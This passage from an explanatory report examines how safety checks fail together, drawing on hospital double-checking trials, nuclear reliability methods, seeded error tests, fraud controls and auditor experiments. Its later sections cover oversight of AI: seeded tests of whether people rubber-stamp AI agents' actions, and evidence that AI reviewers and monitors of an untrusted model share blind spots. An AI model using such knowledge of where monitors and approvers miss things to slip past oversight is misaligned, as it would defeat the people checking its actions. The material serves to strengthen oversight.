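The best reply is that the table already includes adversarial conditions, since it covers which techniques would survive deception and collusion. Using techniques with different weaknesses also makes an adversary's task harder, because no single trick defeats them all.

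This reply is a reason to look for different failure modes, but the table still doesn't show how safe a combination would be. The table covers one condition at a time, while an adversary would choose which conditions to combine. To judge debate and representation engineering together, researchers would have to test them against models trying to defeat both at once.

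## How to measure whether checks fail together

Dung and Mai's table shows where safety techniques might fail together. Finding out whether a particular set of checks does fail together requires measuring the conditional miss rate. Watching people work is the easiest way to start, but it seldom produces that rate. Planting known errors takes more effort but does produce it.

### Watching the checks

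Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. Many ask for an independent double-check, in which each nurse goes through the steps without hearing the other's answers. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence the result, such as which drug to expect.

In 2016 researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Trained observers recorded each step on a handheld computer, including whether one nurse had given the other information that could influence the second check. To find errors, a reviewer compared each dose with the patient's chart without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

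Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Two nurses completed a check for 93.5% of these, so an audit of compliance would have found little wrong. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In the other 3,296, one nurse had primed the other. The policy explained the procedure step by step and included a flow chart, so vague instructions were not to blame.

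The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 with an incomplete check or none. They classed any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from errors of timing, so these figures do not mean that seven in ten children got the wrong medicine. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, especially as only 231 doses went without a full check. The researchers found too few independent checks to establish whether they work.

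The double-check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nearly all these checks were primed too, so even a primed check may help when nurses ask for it because they are unsure. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in other ways.

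*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, helps explain why nurses skip these checks or prime each other. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms hinder the checks, and sometimes no second nurse is free. Some junior nurses hesitate to challenge a senior one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of three wards in northern England. On one ward, a computer trolley took up one person's space in the medicine room, which became overcrowded when two nurses worked there.

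One British study in the review divided the process into 15 steps. Nurses double-checked 11 of them more than 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A second person could probably help most by calculating the dose separately. A hospital that recorded only whether two people had signed would not have noticed the gap, just as Heartland's examiners could not tell from the bank's records whether an employee would refuse the chief executive.

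Zhao and colleagues found that training, visual reminders and barcode systems had improved compliance in some hospitals, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Researchers have often failed to record whether checks were independent or primed, which is the distinction that matters most. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review of 13 studies, found only three that reported whether and how they had separated the two.

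Close observation can also show how a check fails. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that reached the simulated patient and that nurses could have caught at the double-check. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. A rule that nurses must check every step could have helped only with the other 15. The 29 may not include mistakes that a double-check corrected, so they do not prove that the second check always failed.

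An organisation can also learn what a check contributes by removing it. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation that followed 4,417 children over 40 months after mandatory double-checking of high-risk medicines ended. Errors, lengths of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. A five-year British programme that began in January 2025 will test single-checking in a controlled trial and count the errors that occur during double-checks (Halligan, 2025).

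The results of such a change depend on how people count errors. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped mandatory double-checks, and its reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. But staff can only report errors they notice, and a second nurse might notice some that the first missed, so removing a useful check could also reduce the number of reports.

### Asking experts to judge the dependence

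Emergencies at nuclear plants are too rare for analysts to measure how often two safeguards fail together. They estimate it instead, most often with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) described THERP in a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

The analyst first estimates N, the probability that the second check would fail if it did not depend on the first. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the two checks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second check fails if the first has failed. The right-hand columns show the results when each check, on its own, fails 1% of the time.

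| Dependence | Second check fails after the first | If N = 1% | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The formulas all have the same form. If a is the degree of dependence, then

conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a)N

with a equal to 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. With probability a, the first failure brings the second with it, and otherwise the second check fails at its usual rate.

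Like the beta-factor formula, this sets a minimum conditional failure rate. Even if the second check never failed by itself, it would still fail after the first 5% of the time at low dependence and 50% of the time at high dependence. Choosing the right dependence level therefore matters much more than estimating N precisely. At high dependence, improving the second checker's own failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would only reduce the conditional miss rate from 50.5% to 50.05%.

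The numbers behind the levels have little support. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have still used them unchanged for more than 40 years. In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann described their error probabilities as adequate for comparing different arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants", a more modest use than predicting how often a particular pair of checks will fail.

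Yang and Park estimated the dependence between paired human actions from experiments in which students operated a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight example pairs ranged from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that dependence can be much stronger than the "low" or "moderate" levels allow.

The estimates are very rough, however. Each rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students. All eight examples had at least one joint failure, so none was a pair that the method would have scored as independent. The researchers also assumed the value of N instead of measuring it. Each student performed both actions, so the results concern one person making two mistakes, which may differ from one person missing another's mistake.

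Yang and Park found that dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the control display, which is relevant to the design of checks. They suggest that sharing the same part of a display may create some of the dependence, although their statistical model explained only about a third of the variation.

In a newer method from the NRC, analysts explain the dependence before they put a number on it. They first decide whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For those in between, they consider how the first failure changes the second person's circumstances. For instance, an operator who misreads an alarm may leave a colleague with less time and a wrong idea of the problem.

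Outside nuclear power, the THERP levels are most useful for testing an organisation's assumptions. A bank that multiplies two approvers' miss rates together is assuming zero dependence. If each approver misses 1% and the bank's managers would describe them as even slightly dependent, they should expect about six times as many joint failures as the multiplication predicts. That difference should be enough to persuade them to collect some data.

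### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, testers place known errors in the normal flow of work, make sure the errors cannot do harm, and record which checks catch each one. Because the testers know which items are bad, they can measure the conditional miss rate directly.

Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 200 planted items, and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, the second reviewer would on average miss a tenth of the 20 items the first missed, so two items would get past both. Suppose the results instead look like this.

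| | Second reviewer catches it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches it | 174 | 6 |
| First reviewer misses it | 6 | 14 |

The conditional miss rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Adding the second reviewer reduced the number of items getting through from 20 to 14. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, the expected number would be two.

The same counts can replace an expert's guess about the THERP level. If the first reviewer misses w items and both miss m, the formula that Yang and Park derived gives

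degree of dependence = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

Here that is (14 − 2)/(20 × 0.9), or 67%, well above the 50% that THERP assigns to high dependence.

The result's precision depends on how many items the first reviewer misses, which is usually far fewer than the number planted. If the first reviewer misses 20 items and the second reviewer also misses 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional miss rate is about 46% to 88%. This interval rules out independence but is too wide to show whether the second reviewer catches half of what reaches them or very little of it. If the first reviewer missed only 1% of items, the organisation would need to plant about 2,000 to get 20 misses, since planting 200 would yield about two.

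A test in which no planted item gets past both reviewers can be falsely reassuring. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint misses in 3,000 planted items is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. So a test of that size with no joint misses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the joint miss rate is below about 0.1%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the claim. If each of two reviewers misses 1% of items, independence would give a joint miss rate of 0.01%. The test result is also consistent with a rate ten times as high. Confirming the lower figure would take about 30,000 planted items with no joint misses, which few organisations could manage.

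The tester also has to decide where to plant the errors. In most organisations the second reviewer sees only what the first has passed, so errors planted at the first stage can measure the conditional miss rate but not how often the second reviewer misses errors in general. The tester can measure that general rate, for comparison, by planting some errors directly at the second stage.

A carefully designed test can also identify the source of the dependence. The tester can attach a colleague's approval to a random half of the planted items before sending them all to the second reviewer. If the reviewer misses more of the approved items, some of the dependence comes from inherited judgment. To test for shared evidence, the tester can plant a falsehood in the document or screen that all the reviewers use. If reviewers still miss the same items when they have separate sources and don't know each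 other's answers, they probably find the same things difficult.

The planted errors should also vary, because people are better at catching some kinds than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff looked for hazards that researchers had set up in a simulated hospital room. 55% noticed a documented allergy, 60% a mismatch between the patient's wristband and the electronic record, and 63% an expired drug. Nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates, and doctors were more likely to notice the allergy. A test that used only expired drugs would have made the nurses look like the better checkers and not shown that a nurse and a doctor might each catch errors the other misses.

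### What planted errors have shown in hospitals

The best test of independent double-checking in hospitals appeared in March 2026. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses, and planted errors among the medicines. One nurse checked some sets of medicines alone, and both nurses checked the other sets separately.

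Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Pairs would have caught about 89% if the two nurses' misses had been independent. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone (33.7%), the second missed about two-thirds of the errors the first had missed (22.3% ÷ 33.7%).

That assumption turns out to be doubtful, which becomes clear when the nurses are divided by experience.

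| | Caught alone | Caught by pairs | Expected from independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Pairs of experienced nurses caught about as many errors as they would if their checks were independent. Pairs of less experienced nurses caught no more errors than nurses working alone, and perhaps fewer, although the difference could be due to chance. For these pairs, the same calculation gives a conditional miss rate of 122%, which is impossible. If the difference is real, the nurses must have checked less well in pairs than alone.

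In the trial, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The researchers call this social loafing, meaning that people make less effort when they share a task. Some of Madoff's investors similarly did less research because the SEC had already examined him, though the first checkers relaxed because a second check was still to come.

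A pair of nurses may catch fewer errors than expected because both miss the same ones, or because each misses more than usual. Comparing single nurses with pairs can't distinguish these causes, but a hospital can distinguish them by recording what each nurse in a pair catches before the two compare answers.

An earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), found that a second nurse could make the first one's judgment worse. It tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check identified the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single-check. Double-checking helped, but most pairs still missed the errors. In some of these pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried her.

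Much better results are possible. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study of dispensing errors in which an independent double-check caught 95% of the errors, a conditional miss rate of 5%, and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Checking a finished prescription may be easier than checking a dose on a busy ward. A study of real errors can also overstate a check's success because the mistakes that everybody missed are the hardest to count, a problem that planting errors avoids.

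Nurses in a simulation know that somebody is studying them, so they may take more care than usual. Testing during real work avoids this if the staff cannot recognise the planted items, but making convincing ones is hard, as the FBI's laboratory found with its decoy fingerprints.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

When nobody has planted errors and an organisation has only two reviewers' lists of the faults they found, it can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

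For two reviewers, the estimate is

total faults ≈ (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

Suppose two reviewers each find 20 faults in a program, including 16 that both find. The second reviewer found 16 of the first's 20, or 80%. If the second reviewer also found 80% of all the faults, the program has 25. Together the reviewers found 24, so one should remain.

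This calculation is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true number of faults. But it assumes that the reviewers find faults independently, which is what is in doubt. If they tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones, the overlap between their lists will make the estimate too low.

Suppose the program really has 40 faults. Half are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any of them. The other half are subtle, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 18 obvious faults and two subtle ones, and they share about 16. These results nearly match the previous example, so the formula again gives about 25 faults. But the reviewers have missed about 16 faults instead of the one the formula implies, and nearly all of those are subtle.

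This problem can get worse as the reviewers agree more. If the second reviewer copies the first's list, both lists contain the same 20 faults, and the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining faults. A manager might mistake this complete agreement for a sign of thorough work.

The estimate can also be too high, for example when an accountant and a lawyer look for different things in a contract and so share very few findings. This error is usually less dangerous, because it leads people to keep looking.

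Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. If the reviewers in the first example had shared 14 faults instead of 16, the estimate would have been about 29, leaving three still to find instead of one. A third reviewer would give more information. If that reviewer found several faults that the other two had missed, the estimate of 25 would be too low.

A better test is to plant a few subtle faults in the same program. If both reviewers find most of the ordinary faults but almost none of the planted ones, the organisation knows not to rely on the overlap between their findings.

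### Measuring approvals of AI agents

Software records each time a user approves an AI agent's action, so companies can easily study these approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these records to decide how independently an agent operates in practice. In its draft scheme for banks, an agent might fill in a loan application and pause for a person's approval before each change to the bank's records. If the approval logs show that people approve almost automatically, the bank should class the agent as one that handles the whole task itself, even though its settings require approval.

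They suggest measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the prompt names the specific thing the action will affect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that changes over time can be revealing. A reviewer may have stopped reading if they approve as often as before but spend less and less time on each request, if they spend as long on a two-line change as on a 200-line one, or if they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

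These signals also have innocent explanations. A person who approves quickly may have become good at the job, and a falling rejection rate may mean that the agent has improved. A reviewer can also stare at a request for a minute without understanding it. The records are better evidence of inadequate review than of proper review. For example, someone who approved a long program in two seconds cannot have reviewed it properly.

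Both groups of researchers therefore also recommend seeded tests, in which the harness occasionally shows the user a materially wrong proposal and blocks it if the user approves. The share of these proposals that the user rejects is much stronger evidence than review time or overall rejection rates. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked this way.

A user with a good catch rate may still add little to the other checks. To find out, the company has to run the same test actions through its automatic classifier and measure how often the user catches the ones it misses. Anthropic's testers did even worse on those actions than on the rest. The test should include more actions that the classifier misses, because the classifier will stop the others anyway.

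A company should be careful about judging individuals by such tests. Someone who catches seven out of ten planted actions might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Pooling many users' results gives a more reliable figure for the whole system, though it can hide a few people who approve everything.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rate employees. They also point out that people may aim for the measure itself. If a company requires users to spend 30 seconds on each approval, some will wait 30 seconds and then click. If it expects them to reject 5% of requests, they may reject harmless ones. Planted actions are harder to game, as long as users cannot tell them from real ones.

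It is also unclear where to draw the line between careful and careless approval. Hsu and colleagues say their thresholds still need testing in real workplaces, and that whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases is an open question. This gap is serious because a user who has learned to spot planted errors may notice a wrong account number but still approve a more unusual error.

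### Deceptions that nobody planted

All these methods work best on failures that someone has already imagined. An observer can see one nurse prime another, but would have seen nothing wrong with Bybit's signers, because they used separate computers and each looked at the transaction. An expert rating how dependent the signers' checks were would have had to know that they all relied on one website, and think that this mattered. Capture-recapture cannot count faults that neither reviewer could find.

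Seeded tests have the same weakness, but it is easier to overlook because they produce such definite numbers. Suppose Bybit had tested its signers by occasionally proposing a transfer to the wrong address. Careful signers would have compared the address with the plan and rejected the transfer every time. After 3,000 such tests with no joint misses, the company could have concluded that its approvals were excellent. But the thieves arranged for the signers to see the correct address. The tests would have accurately measured whether signers caught wrong addresses they could see, but not whether they could catch this attack.

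Deceptions of a kind that nobody planted can account for most of the risk even if they are rare. If 0.1% of planted items get past every check, but one real attack in a hundred is of a kind that nobody planted and that every check misses, the true joint miss rate is about 1.1%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not detect the other 1%. An attacker who can choose will prefer the kind that works, so its share of real attacks may be much higher than one in a hundred.

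An organisation can reduce this problem by having people who did not design the checks invent the tests, and by rewarding them for getting past the checks. If two such teams work separately, the organisation can also roughly estimate how many ways past the checks neither team has found. Suppose each team finds ten ways and five of them are the same. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is then 20, and the teams have found 15, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious ways first.

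## How to make checks independent, and what it costs

No test can include every deception, but an organisation can often see that two of its checks depend on each other, and it can change that without knowing how the next fraud will work. The right change depends on why the checks are linked. Blind verification, as used at the FBI's laboratory, prevents the first checker's answer from influencing the second checker. It doesn't help when nobody else ever looks at a person's work, or when an employee who notices a problem has to report it to whoever caused it.

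### Required leave and rotation

Many banks make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave each year while somebody else does their work. A second person then sees the records without anyone having to suspect a colleague first. This works best against frauds that need constant attention. A clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's has to keep doing so, and a substitute may discover the scheme within days. Rotating staff between jobs has the same effect and also stops two colleagues from approving each other's work for years.

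Leave works as a check only if the person away cannot log in or phone in instructions, and a substitute does the work instead of letting it pile up. Pulaski's chief executive was away ill during an examination in 2023, yet nobody confirmed until December 2024 that deposits were missing. Leave would have done even less at Heartland, because the ten wires went out in under six weeks and any substitute for Hanes would have been one of his subordinates.

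The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers, reported by the investigators who worked on them. Only 27% of the employers had job rotation or required leave. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the rest, and the frauds against them typically lasted eight months instead of 12.

Enforced leave and rotation probably explain only part of the lower losses. All 18 controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower median losses, and victim organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations that have one are probably better run in other ways, and the same may be true of those that enforce leave.

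### Reports that bypass a superior

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, far more than internal audit (15%) or management review (13%). External audits exposed no more than 3%, although 83% of the victims had their financial statements audited. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. These people often know things that are not in the documents an approver sees, so a tip can provide a check that relies on neither the same evidence nor a superior's judgment.

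The reporting line can undo this advantage. Many whistleblowers did not use a formal channel, and 32% of these went first to their direct supervisor. If the supervisor trusts the culprit, or is the culprit, the warning may go no further. This matters most for frauds by owners and executives, which had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for those by ordinary employees.

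A reporting channel therefore has to lead to someone the accused cannot dismiss or instruct, such as an outside director or a regulator. Heartland's worried employee reached the board only by telling a customer. Small organisations, where one person is most likely to dominate, rarely have a better route. Only 24% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

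The evidence that training produces more tips is weaker than it looks. ACFE calculates that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to give a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave such tips were trained and 29% were not. But 67% of all victim organisations trained their employees, so trained people would have supplied most of the tips even if training made no difference.

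### Confirmation through a separate channel

When several checkers share evidence, one of them needs a source that the person making the request did not supply. For a payment, that source can be a phone call to the person who supposedly ordered it. The number should come from records made before the request arrived, since a fraudster who writes the e-mail can also include a false phone number. It is also better to ask "What payments have you ordered today?" than "Did you order this one?", because a busy executive may say yes to the second question without thinking.

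This kind of call confirms that a request is genuine, but not that it is sensible. It would probably have stopped the Arup fraud, but it would not have helped at Heartland, because Hanes really had ordered the wires. Someone there needed to confirm what the money was for with a person other than Hanes.

### Limits and rebuilds that require no trust

A fixed limit does not require anybody to judge whether a request is honest. If Heartland's correspondent bank had refused to send more than $5 million in large wires over any 30 days, the 39-day fraud could have cost at most $10 million, less than Heartland's capital. Heartland's actual limits failed because its employees could get around them. ACFE reports that overriding existing controls was the main weakness behind 19% of frauds. A limit is much stronger if an outside party enforces it and any increase takes effect only after several days.

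Reproducible builds do something similar for software. Rebuilding XZ from its public code could have exposed the extra code in Jia Tan's release, but users would still have had to trust the public code. Tan could have put the whole backdoor there, and every rebuild would then have matched the release.

The people rebuilding a program can also all fail for the same reason. In a 1984 lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, can secretly insert a backdoor. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted program. At least one of them should use a different compiler, though comparing the outputs is then more complicated.

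### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An outside auditor may have no superior in the organisation to defer to, but usually depends on the organisation for future work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the organisation no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still brought in work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at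 a textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors probably reported readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
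- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

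Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The figures imply that auditors missed roughly two-thirds of violations under the old system and one in seven under the new one. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come just from selecting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the colleges found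 14%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of seldom imposing its harshest penalties unless a plant was far over the limit. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers reduced the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

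Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubted that higher pay alone would have changed much, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the people repeating the readings might start colluding with the auditors if the system lasted longer.

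### Who will choose, pay and check the auditors of AI developers?

In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited organisation hired the auditor directly. Audits of AI developers seem likely to start the same way. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

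A company normally chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace it with a more agreeable one. Gujarat's auditors were also separate firms, so requiring the auditor to be independent of the developer may not be enough. Under the accord's timetable, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should measure.

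A government could copy the Gujarat system by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from the fees. This would be harder with six companies than with hundreds of factories. Few audit firms have the expertise, and if one of them audited most of the industry, the problems it tends to miss would go unnoticed at most of the companies. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than one year for complex clients.

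Somebody also has to check the auditors. Repeating the audit at 20% of six companies would cover only about one company a year, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests at every company. A second team could rerun an auditor's test of whether a model helps with hacking if the developer supplies the same version of the model. It is harder to recheck a finding that the company followed its own safety procedures. If both teams read the same company documents, they share evidence, as Madoff's checkers did. They would need access to the original logs and to employees the company did not select.

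Accurate reports would then need consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat probably cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer with a bad audit may have little reason to change if nobody can penalise it or delay its releases.

### Is an AI reviewer an independent check?

Using one AI model to check another is much cheaper than hiring an auditor, and a model does not get tired or worry about contradicting its boss. But different companies train their models on similar data in similar ways, so the models may do poorly on the same tasks.

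*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

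Similarity also affects how models grade each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model, from Meta, was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

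A panel of models may therefore add much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. However, Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with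 most of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

Mathematics avoids that problem because the answers are clearly right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2.1%. Measuring pairs can therefore underestimate how often all the models in a panel fail together, though 17 problems is a small number.

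Taking the reviewer model from another company may only slightly reduce how often it accepts the same false claims as the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 openly available models, mainly by comparing what simple classifiers could read from the models' internal activity when the models considered false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly.

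Their formula helps explain why. If two checks wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on the checks' accuracy, so lowering the correlation does not reduce it. When the two checks are equally accurate, dividing by p gives a conditional miss rate of p + ρ(1 − p), which has the same form as the nuclear analysts' THERP formula. The table applies the two measured correlations to pairs of equally accurate checks.

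| Each check accepts | Both accept, same family (ρ = 0.36) | Both accept, different families (ρ = 0.26) | Both accept, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of false claims | 13.0% | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| 5% of false claims | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.25% |

For inaccurate reviewers, improving accuracy helps more than using different families. Cutting each reviewer's error rate from 25% to 20% within the same family would lower the share of false claims that both miss from 13.0% to 9.8%. For accurate reviewers, correlation accounts for most of the shared errors, so using different families removes a larger proportion of them. Even with different families, though, the accurate pair would miss about six times as many false claims as independent reviewers would.

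Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models label both statements true, they must share a mistake. This exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot expose a shared error when both models label a false statement true and its opposite false.

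An AI reviewer is worth having, but an organisation should not multiply the reviewer's miss rate by another model's as if the two were independent. The same problem can arise when automated monitoring of an untrusted model is combined with human audits, since the people may miss the same actions as the monitors. Adding a different kind of evidence often helps more, for example by running a program instead of asking a second model whether it looks correct.

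### Sagan's case against extra checkers

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. They can introduce shared errors, and each new guard is another insider who might help a thief. Guards may put in less effort because they expect others to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. One of Sagan's examples was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986. The backup seals in its booster rocket joints gave managers false confidence, but the cold impaired both the primary and backup seals.

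All three effects can be put into one formula. Let c be the new check's conditional miss rate, e the factor by which the original check's miss rate changes, and r the factor by which the organisation increases its risky activity. Then

new harm / old harm = c × e × r

Suppose a new check misses half of the problems that reach it, the original checker relaxes and misses 40% more, and managers approve 50% more risky projects. The number of problems that get through is then 0.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was before, an increase of 5%.

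If the new check were independent and missed only 10%, the same formula would give 0.21, and harm would still fall by almost four-fifths. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against weak, dependent checks that an organisation adds because they are easy. The danger from insiders also depends on the design. An extra guard whose key opens the vault only together with a colleague's adds much less risk than one who can open it alone.

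A second check also doesn't always reduce the first checker's effort. The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial caught fewer errors when a colleague was going to check after them, but Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they knew that someone might repeat their readings, although they were also paid better and no longer depended on the plant. The difference may be that the second nurse was there to catch mistakes, while the engineering colleges were grading the auditors. An organisation can get some of the same benefit by telling first checkers how many errors the second check found in their work.

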